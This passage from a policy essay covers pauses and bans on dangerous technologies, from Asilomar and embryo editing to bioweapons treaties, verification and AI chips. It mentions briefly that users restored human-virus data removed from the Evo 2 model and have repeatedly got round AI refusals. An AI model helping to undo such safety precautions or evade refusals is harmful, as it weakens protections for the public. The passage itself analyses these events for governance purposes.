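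They also planned for the pause to end. They asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. Their condition for ending the pause was not demanding, since either a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate containment would meet it. Their closing sentence required even less, only "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the outstanding questions.

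In his letter to Dyson, Berg agreed that people should carefully consider the consequences of not doing something, but stressed that the deferral was temporary and voluntary. The signers had no moral objection to the research, and most were committed to doing it themselves once they had found a safe way. Berg compared their position with that of an early radiologist who might have recognised the danger of too many X-rays and warned everyone else. He doubted that the resulting precautions would have held medicine back much. In fact, many early radiologists lost fingers or died of cancer before their profession took such precautions.

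Berg also wondered whether Dyson had read the wrong version of the 1974 letter. He enclosed the version from *Science*, whose last paragraph acknowledged that the pause had drawbacks.

### The rules agreed at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead with suitable safeguards. They had learned little about the hazards in the seven months since the letter, and admitted that evaluating them had proved extremely difficult. But they now saw how to construct bacteria and plasmids that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory, which they thought could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

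The pause ended because biologists had a promising method of containment, although they still knew little about the danger. If the 1974 letter had required both containment and a better understanding of the danger, instead of either one, the pause would probably have lasted until the late 1970s.

The participants matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
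|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting monkey DNA into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
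| High | Making a dangerous germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Too high for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | Do not do the experiment |

Growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product also belonged in the last row. The meeting therefore replaced the original pause with a set of rules and a narrower pause. Biologists could now work with DNA from animal viruses in weakened bacteria, under moderate precautions, but still could not copy toxin genes. Berg and colleagues called the categories interim and recommended reassessing them at annual meetings, because they wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning, when people knew least.

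### How the rules loosened, and what followed

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar statement, and the researchers it funded had to follow them. That year Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, produced a strain of *E. coli* that could not build its cell wall without a chemical scarce in the human gut. If this safeguard failed, the bacteria would still face natural enemies, which mirror bacteria might not have.

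In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then did one of the experiments deferred after the 1974 letter. In a maximum-security laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice.

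The rules hindered some research while they were strict. In 1978 a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert wanted to copy the human insulin gene, which required the highest level of containment. The group flew to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, but came home with rat insulin DNA because a sample had been contaminated. Genentech, a small California company, and its partners had meanwhile built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict in the same way, and they succeeded first.

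Diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cows while they waited, so a delay of months probably did them little harm. Other patients had worse alternatives. Until 1985, children who lacked growth hormone received hormone extracted from corpses, and some of them later died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a brain disease transmitted by the extract. Hormone made by genetically engineered bacteria replaced the extract. Recombinant methods also produced a hepatitis B vaccine in 1986 and, in the 1990s, a blood-clotting protein for haemophiliacs, thousands of whom had caught HIV from donated blood. If the pause of 1974 had become permanent, patients would have suffered for lack of these products.

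This pause is the best evidence that scientists can stop, learn something and start again. But it is poor evidence that pausing can prevent a catastrophe, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than the signers had feared.

### Who and what Asilomar left out

About 150 scientists attended, most of them molecular biologists, according to ISAAA AfriCenter, an African biotechnology organisation. A few lawyers also attended. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, says critics resented scientists discussing public safety without the public, though the organisers eventually admitted some journalists. Many of those who decided the work could resume hoped to do it themselves. This may help explain why everyone had obeyed the pause, and it does not make their decision wrong. But any safety condition is weaker when the people it restrains also judge whether they have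 met it.

The members also came from a narrow range of scientific fields. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that very little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in nature, and that molecular biologists generally did not study this. They recommended that molecular biologists work with people who did.

The agenda left out biological weapons because, according to Rice University, people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely resolved the problem. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Air locks and weakened bacteria help protect people from accidents, but not from a government that spreads germs deliberately.

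The anniversary meeting in February 2025 was broader, with more than 300 participants and discussion of weapons, AI and organisms that people release on purpose. Jonathan Silberg, a biologist at Rice, pointed out that farmers now use engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres of US farmland. A rule that allows work only if nothing can escape makes no sense for an organism designed to live in a field, so one group discussed "environmental safety levels" alongside the laboratory ones.

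Another group discussed Evo 2, an AI model that can generate genetic sequences. Its developers had left human viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online. The biologists of 1975 could rely on containment partly because they could keep bacteria in a sealed room, but developers can't contain a model once others have downloaded it.

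The wider membership seems to have made agreement harder. The organisers did not seek a single statement like the one from 1975, and a proposal needed support from only a tenth of the participants to be published. One participant wrote for NC State that what emerged was "not consensus". Even with the wider membership, the participant who wrote the ISAAA AfriCenter account was one of only a few Africans there.

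### Heritable genome editing

Biologists tried to repeat the success of Asilomar when CRISPR made it practical to edit human embryos. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes an international summit in December 2015, chaired by David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter. The summit called heritable editing "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about its safety and there was "broad societal consensus".

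In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the experiment exposed the twins to the risks of editing for very little benefit. A Chinese court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

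The statements of 2015 had not stopped He Jiankui, and later ones may have encouraged him. In 2017 a report from the US National Academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that the report called for neither immediate use nor a moratorium. He Jiankui cited the report when he sought ethical approval. The German Ethics Council saw a wider change in opinion, from forbidding the practice while its risks were unknown to permitting it if they were known. The two positions sound almost the same, but a researcher who reads the second may conclude that only a technical problem remains.

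In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical uses of heritable gene editing. The signers included Berg and two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. They wanted each country to promise a period with no clinical use, and suggested that five years "might be appropriate", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). After that, according to *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, evaluated the case openly and had broad agreement among its own people. Different countries could reach different decisions. The moratorium would not cover laboratory research or treatments whose genetic changes patients cannot pass on.

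The proposal met objections from several sides. Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR editing, declined to sign and told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that it was "effectively just rehashing" several years of discussion. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), the heads of three scientific academies shared the signers' concerns but focused on a commission to define criteria for clinical use. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* called a moratorium the minimum and asked for a legally binding prohibition.

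Kaan and colleagues doubted that a moratorium would work, because researchers could move to a country with looser rules. They preferred an agreement among scientists that could change with the evidence. Journals, funders, universities and fertility clinics would enforce it by refusing to deal with anyone who broke it. This pressure matters a great deal to academics but less to privately funded companies that don't need to publish.

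### The companies and the ten-year call

Such companies appeared in 2025. In August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, which NPR (2025) described as the first to say publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. It closed in March 2026 after what she called a conflict between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics. A third company, Preventive, raised almost $30 million, reportedly in part from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Its founder says the work is still preclinical, as USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports, but the company has looked at places abroad where the rules may be more flexible.

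Origin Genomics promised to operate only in the United States, limit itself to research and advance "only when safety thresholds are met", but its launch announcement did not specify the thresholds. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company was testing its technology on cells and hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company has in effect set its own safety condition, and it would profit from deciding that it had met that condition.

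In May 2025, three professional societies for cell and gene therapy responded to the renewed interest in heritable editing by calling for a ten-year global moratorium. Bruce Levine, a former president of one of them, said in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) that they chose ten years because the tools to make such editing safe would not exist for at least a decade. The societies also wanted governments to strengthen their bans, and asked that anyone doing unsanctioned work lose access to money, academic credit and equipment. Their members develop treatments that edit a patient's own cells, and they feared that a disaster with embryos would discredit those treatments too.

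Six months later, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) added that heritable editing must remain off-limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical justification and proof of safety over several generations. It did not explain what would happen if these conditions were still unmet after ten years.

### When a pause becomes abandonment

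An end date that keeps moving is one warning sign, because a pause works like a ban if people extend it whenever it is about to expire. The five-year pause suggested in 2019 would have ended in March 2024, but by May 2025 the proposed end was ten years away. That may be a reasonable response to slow progress.

Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that for about a decade the US Congress has used its yearly spending bills to prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial with edited embryos. The ban lasts only a year at a time, but Congress has never said what would persuade it to stop renewing the ban. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks it has allowed time for a public discussion, but sees less interest among scientists in having one.

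A safety condition can also require evidence that takes longer to collect than the intended pause. The societies want data from several generations of primates. Macaques, which laboratories often use, take about four years to mature, so breeding three generations would take at least twelve years, and following the third generation into old age would take another twenty or more. Marmosets mature in under two years, so the choice of species could determine whether the condition amounts to a delay or a ban.

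Some conditions for ending a pause may be impossible to meet in the obvious way. CRISPR often edits some cells of an embryo and not others, which is called mosaicism, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If 10 per cent of an embryo's cells carry a bad edit and a doctor tests five at random, the chance that all five look normal is about 59 per cent. More careful testing cannot solve this, because testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Researchers would need an editing method reliable enough to make the test unnecessary, or a way to edit the cells that produce sperm and check them before fertilisation.

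Estimates of how quickly that might happen differ. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The three societies expected the necessary research to take much more than a decade. Max Berry, the co-founder of another company, told a meeting in California that with enough money someone could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, but he was not estimating how soon it would be safe.

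The demand for a compelling medical need could go unmet the longest, because better editing would not satisfy it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only the few whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites an estimate of fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States, although there may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common. If these cases are too few to count as compelling, the ten-year pause is a permanent ban on medical uses too. Berry instead argued from the same scarcity that the real purpose of editing embryos was enhancement.

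A pause is more likely to end if people can research the dangers that prompted it. After Asilomar, the NIH paid for tests of the hazards, and its own scientists ran some of them. The US government does not fund research on human embryos, so much of the evidence about editing them will have to come from other countries or from companies that want a favourable answer. Anyone who intends a pause to be temporary has a reason to pay for independent research during it.

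### Whether anyone can meet a condition of consensus

Scientific consensus is an achievable condition for ending a pause when scientists can safely test what they disagree about. Biologists came to agree about recombinant DNA because they could give the modified bacteria to mice and see what happened. Consensus is much harder to reach when the decisive test would be the dangerous act itself. Animal studies cannot show for certain that a child whose genes were edited will be healthy at 60, so requiring that certainty before the first such birth would amount to a ban.

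Public consensus is harder to define. ASGCT's *NIH’s Collins Calls for Germline Gene Editing Moratorium at Policy Summit* (2019) reports that Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, asked "Who speaks for society?" in a speech that year supporting a moratorium. Kaan and colleagues thought the phrase "broad societal consensus" misleading, because poverty and other circumstances exclude much of the world from any such discussion. Polls are also inconclusive. Undark describes a 2020 survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

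The level of agreement required greatly affects whether a condition for ending a pause can be met. Suppose that 20 countries each have an independent 90 per cent chance of approving some use. There is only about a 12 per cent chance that all 20 approve, but about a 99 per cent chance that at least 15 do. A requirement for "consensus" that doesn't specify how many must agree could therefore be nearly impossible or nearly certain to be met. The conditions in the 2025 statement on superintelligence have the same uncertainty.

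Consent is easier to obtain when a particular body has the authority to give it. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months, and later extended the pause. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the council agreed. Cambridge could do this because the people most exposed to an accident lived in the city and elected the council. A child born from an edited embryo might have descendants in any country, so no council represents everyone affected.

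## Whether a field can be stopped

In 1977 the Cambridge city council could restrict genetic engineering at Harvard, but not in Moscow or Tokyo. Many people think this kind of limit makes it futile to abandon a technology, however dangerous. Some mean that somebody will eventually develop it anyway. Others mean that people will break any ban, or that a ban only some people obey is worse than none.

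These claims have different consequences. A person could believe that someone will build every possible weapon by the year 3000 and still support a ban that delays one of them until 2100. Laws against murder are worth having even though people break them. But if a ban that only some people obey increases the danger, governments should oppose a ban unless they can get everyone to obey it.

### Whether development is inevitable

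Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of the first claim. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates it with helicopters, which flew more than four centuries after Leonardo da Vinci sketched a flying machine with a rotating screw. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s, and engineers in London completed most of one in 1991.

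Sandberg adds that the engineers of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. A workable machine therefore went unbuilt for well over a century, which is as much evidence for long delays as for inevitability. The conjecture also has no deadline, so an unbuilt machine can never refute it.

The conjecture is false if taken literally, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and any civilisation has too little time and matter to build most of them. Sandberg therefore reads it as the claim that an advanced civilisation will either have each significant capability or be able to get it if somebody wants it. This version is more plausible but a weaker objection to relinquishment, because a civilisation that knew how to make mirror bacteria and never made them would still be consistent with it.

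Competition is the usual reason for expecting somebody to go ahead. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, wrote that when one country or culture stopped its own growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker, would have no such rivals. On this account, a permanent ban is possible only under something like the world authority that von Neumann thought a ban would need. The argument is most persuasive for technologies that make a country richer or stronger, which mirror bacteria would not do.

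Most scholars who study technology reject *technological determinism*, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt to it. They think people's choices and institutions shape what gets built. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) points out that politicians and AI developers still tend to discuss AI as a force acting on society from outside.

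Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, looks for evidence in societies that developed in unusual ways. His *No True Scotland* mentions Cahokia, a Native American city near the Mississippi that dominated its region without a writing system. He argues against dismissing such cases as pre-industrial, since historians still disagree about which earlier inventions made the industrial revolution possible. His examples are good evidence that people can meet similar needs with very different tools, but weaker evidence that rival states would all leave a powerful weapon unbuilt.

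The economist Matt Clancy outlines arguments on both sides. The range of possible inventions is enormous, people explore it haphazardly, and technologies that get an early lead tend to keep it. But the useful part of that range may be small, and there may be many routes to it. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so stopping either one would have made little difference.

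Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that nuclear bombs might soon be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The United States later built the bomb to beat Germany to it, but Technology and Society recounts that Germany never made a sustained attempt. The Americans could not have known this in 1939. If they had been able to check, they might have felt less need to race.

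### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Maas has also collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, abandoned it or never built it. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 essay on them for Verfassungsblog, includes the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. By Maas's count, governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

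In many of the cases, nobody could build the technology or nobody wanted it, so they are not examples of relinquishment. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the batteries of the time also stored very little energy. It credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam War, but the American military stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before the treaty against such methods. The technique had also never been reliable. Teller's bomb would have had little military use, since much smaller ones could already destroy a city.

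Other cases are more convincing. Sweden had the scientists and industry to make nuclear weapons but gave up trying in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Both decisions had several causes, including changes in the threats these countries faced.

Maas chose the cases because they looked like restraint or delay, rated the strength of the restraint subjectively, and says that many need much more research. Nobody has made a matching list of the times people pursued a tempting but dangerous technology. Restraint would be normal if there were 40 such cases, but very rare if there were 20,000. Maas reasonably suspects that his own list may be too short, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned design would never have worked. Even a longer list of restraint, though, would not show how often people went ahead.

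Sandberg looked at failed bans as well as successful ones. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for the ban, but shops there now sell it freely. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption with export controls, but computer code was too easy to copy. By contrast, states agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle, and interest in such weapons has stayed low.

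He concluded that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small facilities and have strong reasons to do so. None of the bans he examined was fully effective.

### Geoengineering, reactors and vaccine trials

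The research group AI Impacts has studied a few cases in more depth, looking for situations in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picked a promising example. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it gives no better idea of how common restraint is.

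*Resisted Technological Temptation* (Jeffrey Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) presents three case studies, the first of which is the plan to cool the Earth by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. It estimates that the plan would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and by mid-century prevent damage worth about a thousand times as much. Until 2006 the subject was taboo among climate scientists, who published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Between 2010 and early 2023 researchers twice tried to run outdoor experiments, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups helped to prevent both. The method therefore remained untested, and governments were unwilling to use it without tests.

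The temptation was smaller than the total benefit suggests. Heninger estimated the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year, which is small for a government that other countries might blame for any later drought. Most of the benefit is also decades away, so governments may not want the technology yet. The restraint on research may not last, since a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments in 2025.

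Nuclear reactors are a better test because many countries have built them. AI Impacts found that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger attributed this to stricter safety rules, especially rules that changed during construction. He estimated that cheaper reactors could have replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, saving $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas instead would have saved almost no money directly and prevented about 2,000 deaths. After the 1973 oil crisis, American demand for electricity also grew more slowly than power companies had expected, giving them another reason to cancel reactors.

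Italy gave up nuclear power more deliberately. It held a referendum after the Chernobyl accident and had closed all four of its reactors by 1990. In 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected new ones. Italy has since imported electricity from France, which gets about 70 per cent of its own from reactors. *Giorgia Meloni's government bets on unproven nuclear tech* (Martuscelli, 2025) reports that the Italian government now plans to return to nuclear power. So a democracy can abandon an important application for 35 years at considerable cost, at least when it can buy the product from a neighbour.

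The last case was human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and deliberately expose them to the disease. During the covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part. Researchers ran one trial, but only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts blames the delay on ethics boards, which are criticized if a trial goes wrong but get little credit if it succeeds. Heninger estimated that faster trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months and saved 90,000 to 110,000 American lives, although a cruder method gave about 20,000.

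His estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but he also reports that preparation, which includes growing the virus and finding a safe dose, takes at least eight months. If preparation had begun in January, when scientists published the virus's genome, a two-month trial would have ended in November at the earliest, the same month the ordinary trials gave their results. The boards may have been too cautious, but technical delays could explain much of what looks like restraint.

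AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that the main reason to doubt all three cases is that it is unclear who could have collected the gains. A power company that replaces coal with nuclear power, for example, is not paid for the lives it saves. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists cases that the group has not investigated, including airships, which lost out to faster aeroplanes, and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, for which manufacturers found substitutes. Together the studies are good evidence that rules and social disapproval can hold back something that would benefit the public, but weaker evidence that they can hold back a technology that would make its owner rich or powerful.

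### The ban on biological weapons

Several governments built biological weapons. The American programme began in 1943, and by the 1960s it could produce the germs that cause anthrax, tularaemia and several other diseases. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

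Military demand for the biological weapons that the United States gave up was fairly weak. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and an infectious one could spread to the attacker's own troops. American nuclear weapons already deterred a major attack. Advisers such as the biologist Matthew Meselson also argued that it was not in the country's interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer states could copy. The decision was still a real relinquishment, since the weapons existed and some officers wanted to keep them.

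The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans holding germs without a peaceful justification, but it set up no inspectorate to check compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Western governments accepted such weak enforcement partly because they thought the weapons had little military value, so a country would gain little by cheating.

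The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make civilian medicines. Biopreparat and the military's laboratories employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons and tried to make germs that resisted antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

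Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose defence research and commercial secrets. Cheating is hard to detect because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and workers can sterilise it before an inspector arrives and start a new batch soon afterwards. In 2022 members set up a working group to consider verification again.

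People did evade this ban on an enormous scale, but it is less clear that the ban did more harm than good. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s and would probably have continued without a treaty. The convention may have encouraged its leaders to expand the programme by offering them a secret lead, and it gave other countries false reassurance. But most members have no such weapons, and Sandberg thinks that the taboo and general political agreement are limiting their spread even without enforcement. The United States kept its nuclear weapons and its defensive research. If it had depended on germ weapons to deter an attack, the same deception could have been disastrous.

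### Whether a leaky ban is worse than none

The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who designed the broadcast architecture, replied to Joy in a June 2000 interview. Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all." He argued that even a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the work to the least responsible people.

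Suppose 100 laboratories do dangerous work, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident every year. A ban closes all but five. The table shows how the chance of at least one accident depends on how careful the remaining laboratories are. The figures are invented, because nobody has good accident rates for secret laboratories.

| Laboratories still working | Yearly risk at each | Chance of an accident in one year | Chance in ten years |
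|---|---|---|---|
| 100, with no ban | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5, just as careful | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 5, ten times less careful | 1% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 5, twenty times less careful | 2% | 9.6% | 64% |

Merkle's claim that an imperfect ban achieves nothing is wrong for accidents. Even if the five laboratories still open are ten times less careful, closing the other 95 roughly halves the yearly risk. The five would have to be about 20 times as dangerous to cancel out the benefit. Under Merkle's 99.99 per cent ban, the remaining laboratories would have to be about 10,000 times as dangerous. He was right, though, to expect less care from people working in secret. At Sverdlovsk, workers reportedly failed to replace an air filter, and officials then concealed the cause.

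The claim is much stronger for deliberate misuse, because a single group that evades the ban may be enough to cause the harm. It is also much stronger for anything that others can copy once someone has made it, such as a computer program, even if the developer means no harm.

Drug laws have had some of the effect Merkle feared. According to Sandberg, recreational drugs were still widely made and used after decades of prohibition, but prohibition had drastically reduced scientific research on them. Scientists were easier to deter than criminals, who were already breaking the law, because scientists need funding, employers and the respect of colleagues. Illegal chemists found new ways to make fentanyl and invented drugs that the law did not yet cover.

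However, a ban can also slow a dangerous group by cutting it off from open research. Suppose the group has a 10 per cent chance of success each year while research is open, and a 2 per cent chance if it has to work alone. Over ten years, a ban would cut its chance of succeeding from about 65 per cent to 18 per cent. But if open research would also have produced a defence that stopped nine attacks in ten, the yearly risk would be 1 per cent without a ban and 2 per cent with one. A partial ban therefore increases the risk from misuse when it weakens defenders more than it slows attackers, and a ban on a whole field is the most likely to do that.

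### What inspectors can check

How many people evade a ban depends largely on how likely they are to be caught. Inspectors are most likely to catch violators when the forbidden work needs a scarce material, takes place in a large facility and ends in a test that others can detect.

Nuclear weapons have all these features. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. Instruments around the world detect nuclear explosions, including North Korea's small first test in 2006.

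Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s without finding its secret programme elsewhere. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Inspectors can warn other governments, but those governments still have to decide what to do. Sandberg thinks that political pressure has done more than law to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

Custom-made DNA is harder to control. Many suppliers check orders against lists of dangerous organisms, but a buyer can split an order between companies or disguise it. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Some laboratories also have small machines for making their own DNA, and someone who already has a dangerous germ can grow more of it without synthetic DNA.

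AI chips share some of the features that make plutonium easier to control. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML. The largest AI systems need data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. But AI Impacts points out that inspectors may find it difficult to distinguish a data centre that is training an AI system from one that is updating a search engine.

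| | Nuclear material | Custom-made DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could count | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Orders for dangerous sequences | Advanced chips |
| Who makes it | A small number of plants, mostly under government control | Many companies, and laboratories with their own machines | A few companies |
| Is a large facility necessary? | Usually | No | For training the largest systems, but not for running many finished ones |
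| Can outsiders detect a test? | Yes, if it is a nuclear explosion | Rarely | Rarely |
| Main ways to evade control | Build a secret plant or leave the treaty | Disguise orders or make the DNA privately | Smuggle chips, hide what they are doing or use fewer |

A bomb will always need a certain amount of plutonium or enriched uranium, but the number of chips needed for a given AI system falls as programmers find more efficient methods. If the number fell by two-thirds every year, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. A limit on chips would have to become stricter every year to keep the same system out of reach. It would also do little about a finished system that somebody had already copied.

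### What checking costs in liberty

Nuclear inspections hardly affect most people. They cost roughly €150 million a year, or about two cents for each person on Earth, and take place mostly at plants whose owners expect them. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a surveillance system that would cost $140 a person and record everybody all the time. The two differ because inspectors can track plutonium without watching people, whereas if anyone could make a weapon at home from ordinary materials, only watching people at home would reveal it.

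Watching everyone would also produce a huge number of false alarms. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people want to destroy civilisation, and that a monitoring system correctly classifies 99 per cent of people. It would identify 7,920 of the 8,000, but would flag about 80 million innocent people, or some 10,000 for every real threat. A system with the same error rate that watched 1,000 factories would wrongly flag about ten. Police could investigate ten factories properly, but with 80 million suspects they would have to ignore most warnings or search many innocent people's homes.

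Governments can sometimes avoid monitoring individual users by controlling a step that every user has to take. Sandberg describes a 2006 American law that stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Some people still found ways to gamble, but the law kept a large American market from developing without anyone having to monitor gamblers' computers. Checks on DNA suppliers and chip makers work in a similar way. Biologists would lose some privacy over what they order, and companies might have to reveal where their chips are and what they are used for, but most people wouldn't notice a change.

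Secrecy also has drawbacks. Since 1952, American officials have been able to order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. An inventor under such an order may be unable to sell or even discuss her work. Sandberg reports that these orders kept technologies from the public and reduced later invention based on those technologies, even after officials lifted the orders.

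The loss of liberty could also be hard to reverse, as Bostrom acknowledged. A ban on a technology that needs only ordinary computers or laboratory equipment might require the kind of surveillance he described for as long as the technology remained dangerous. A treaty that covers a few hundred uranium plants is much easier to leave or amend.

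## Artificial intelligence: stopping the field, banning superintelligence or restricting uses

Some people want to end all work on AI. Others want to ban only superintelligence, or to slow down the most advanced projects. The European Union has banned a short list of uses, while the Trump administration wants hardly any limits. Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count plutonium, but governments would first have to agree on which uses of the chips to ban.

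### Stopping all of it

In October 2026 the environmental website Resilience published an article called *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now*. Hardly any politicians call for this. The best argument for stopping the whole field is that safe uses may be harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in genetic engineering. Bacteria engineered to make insulin are no use to someone who wants to start a plague, but a general-purpose AI model that can repair a company's software can also find the flaws a criminal would exploit, because both skills come from the same billions of parameters. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the skill remains in the model, and users have repeatedly found ways around the refusals.

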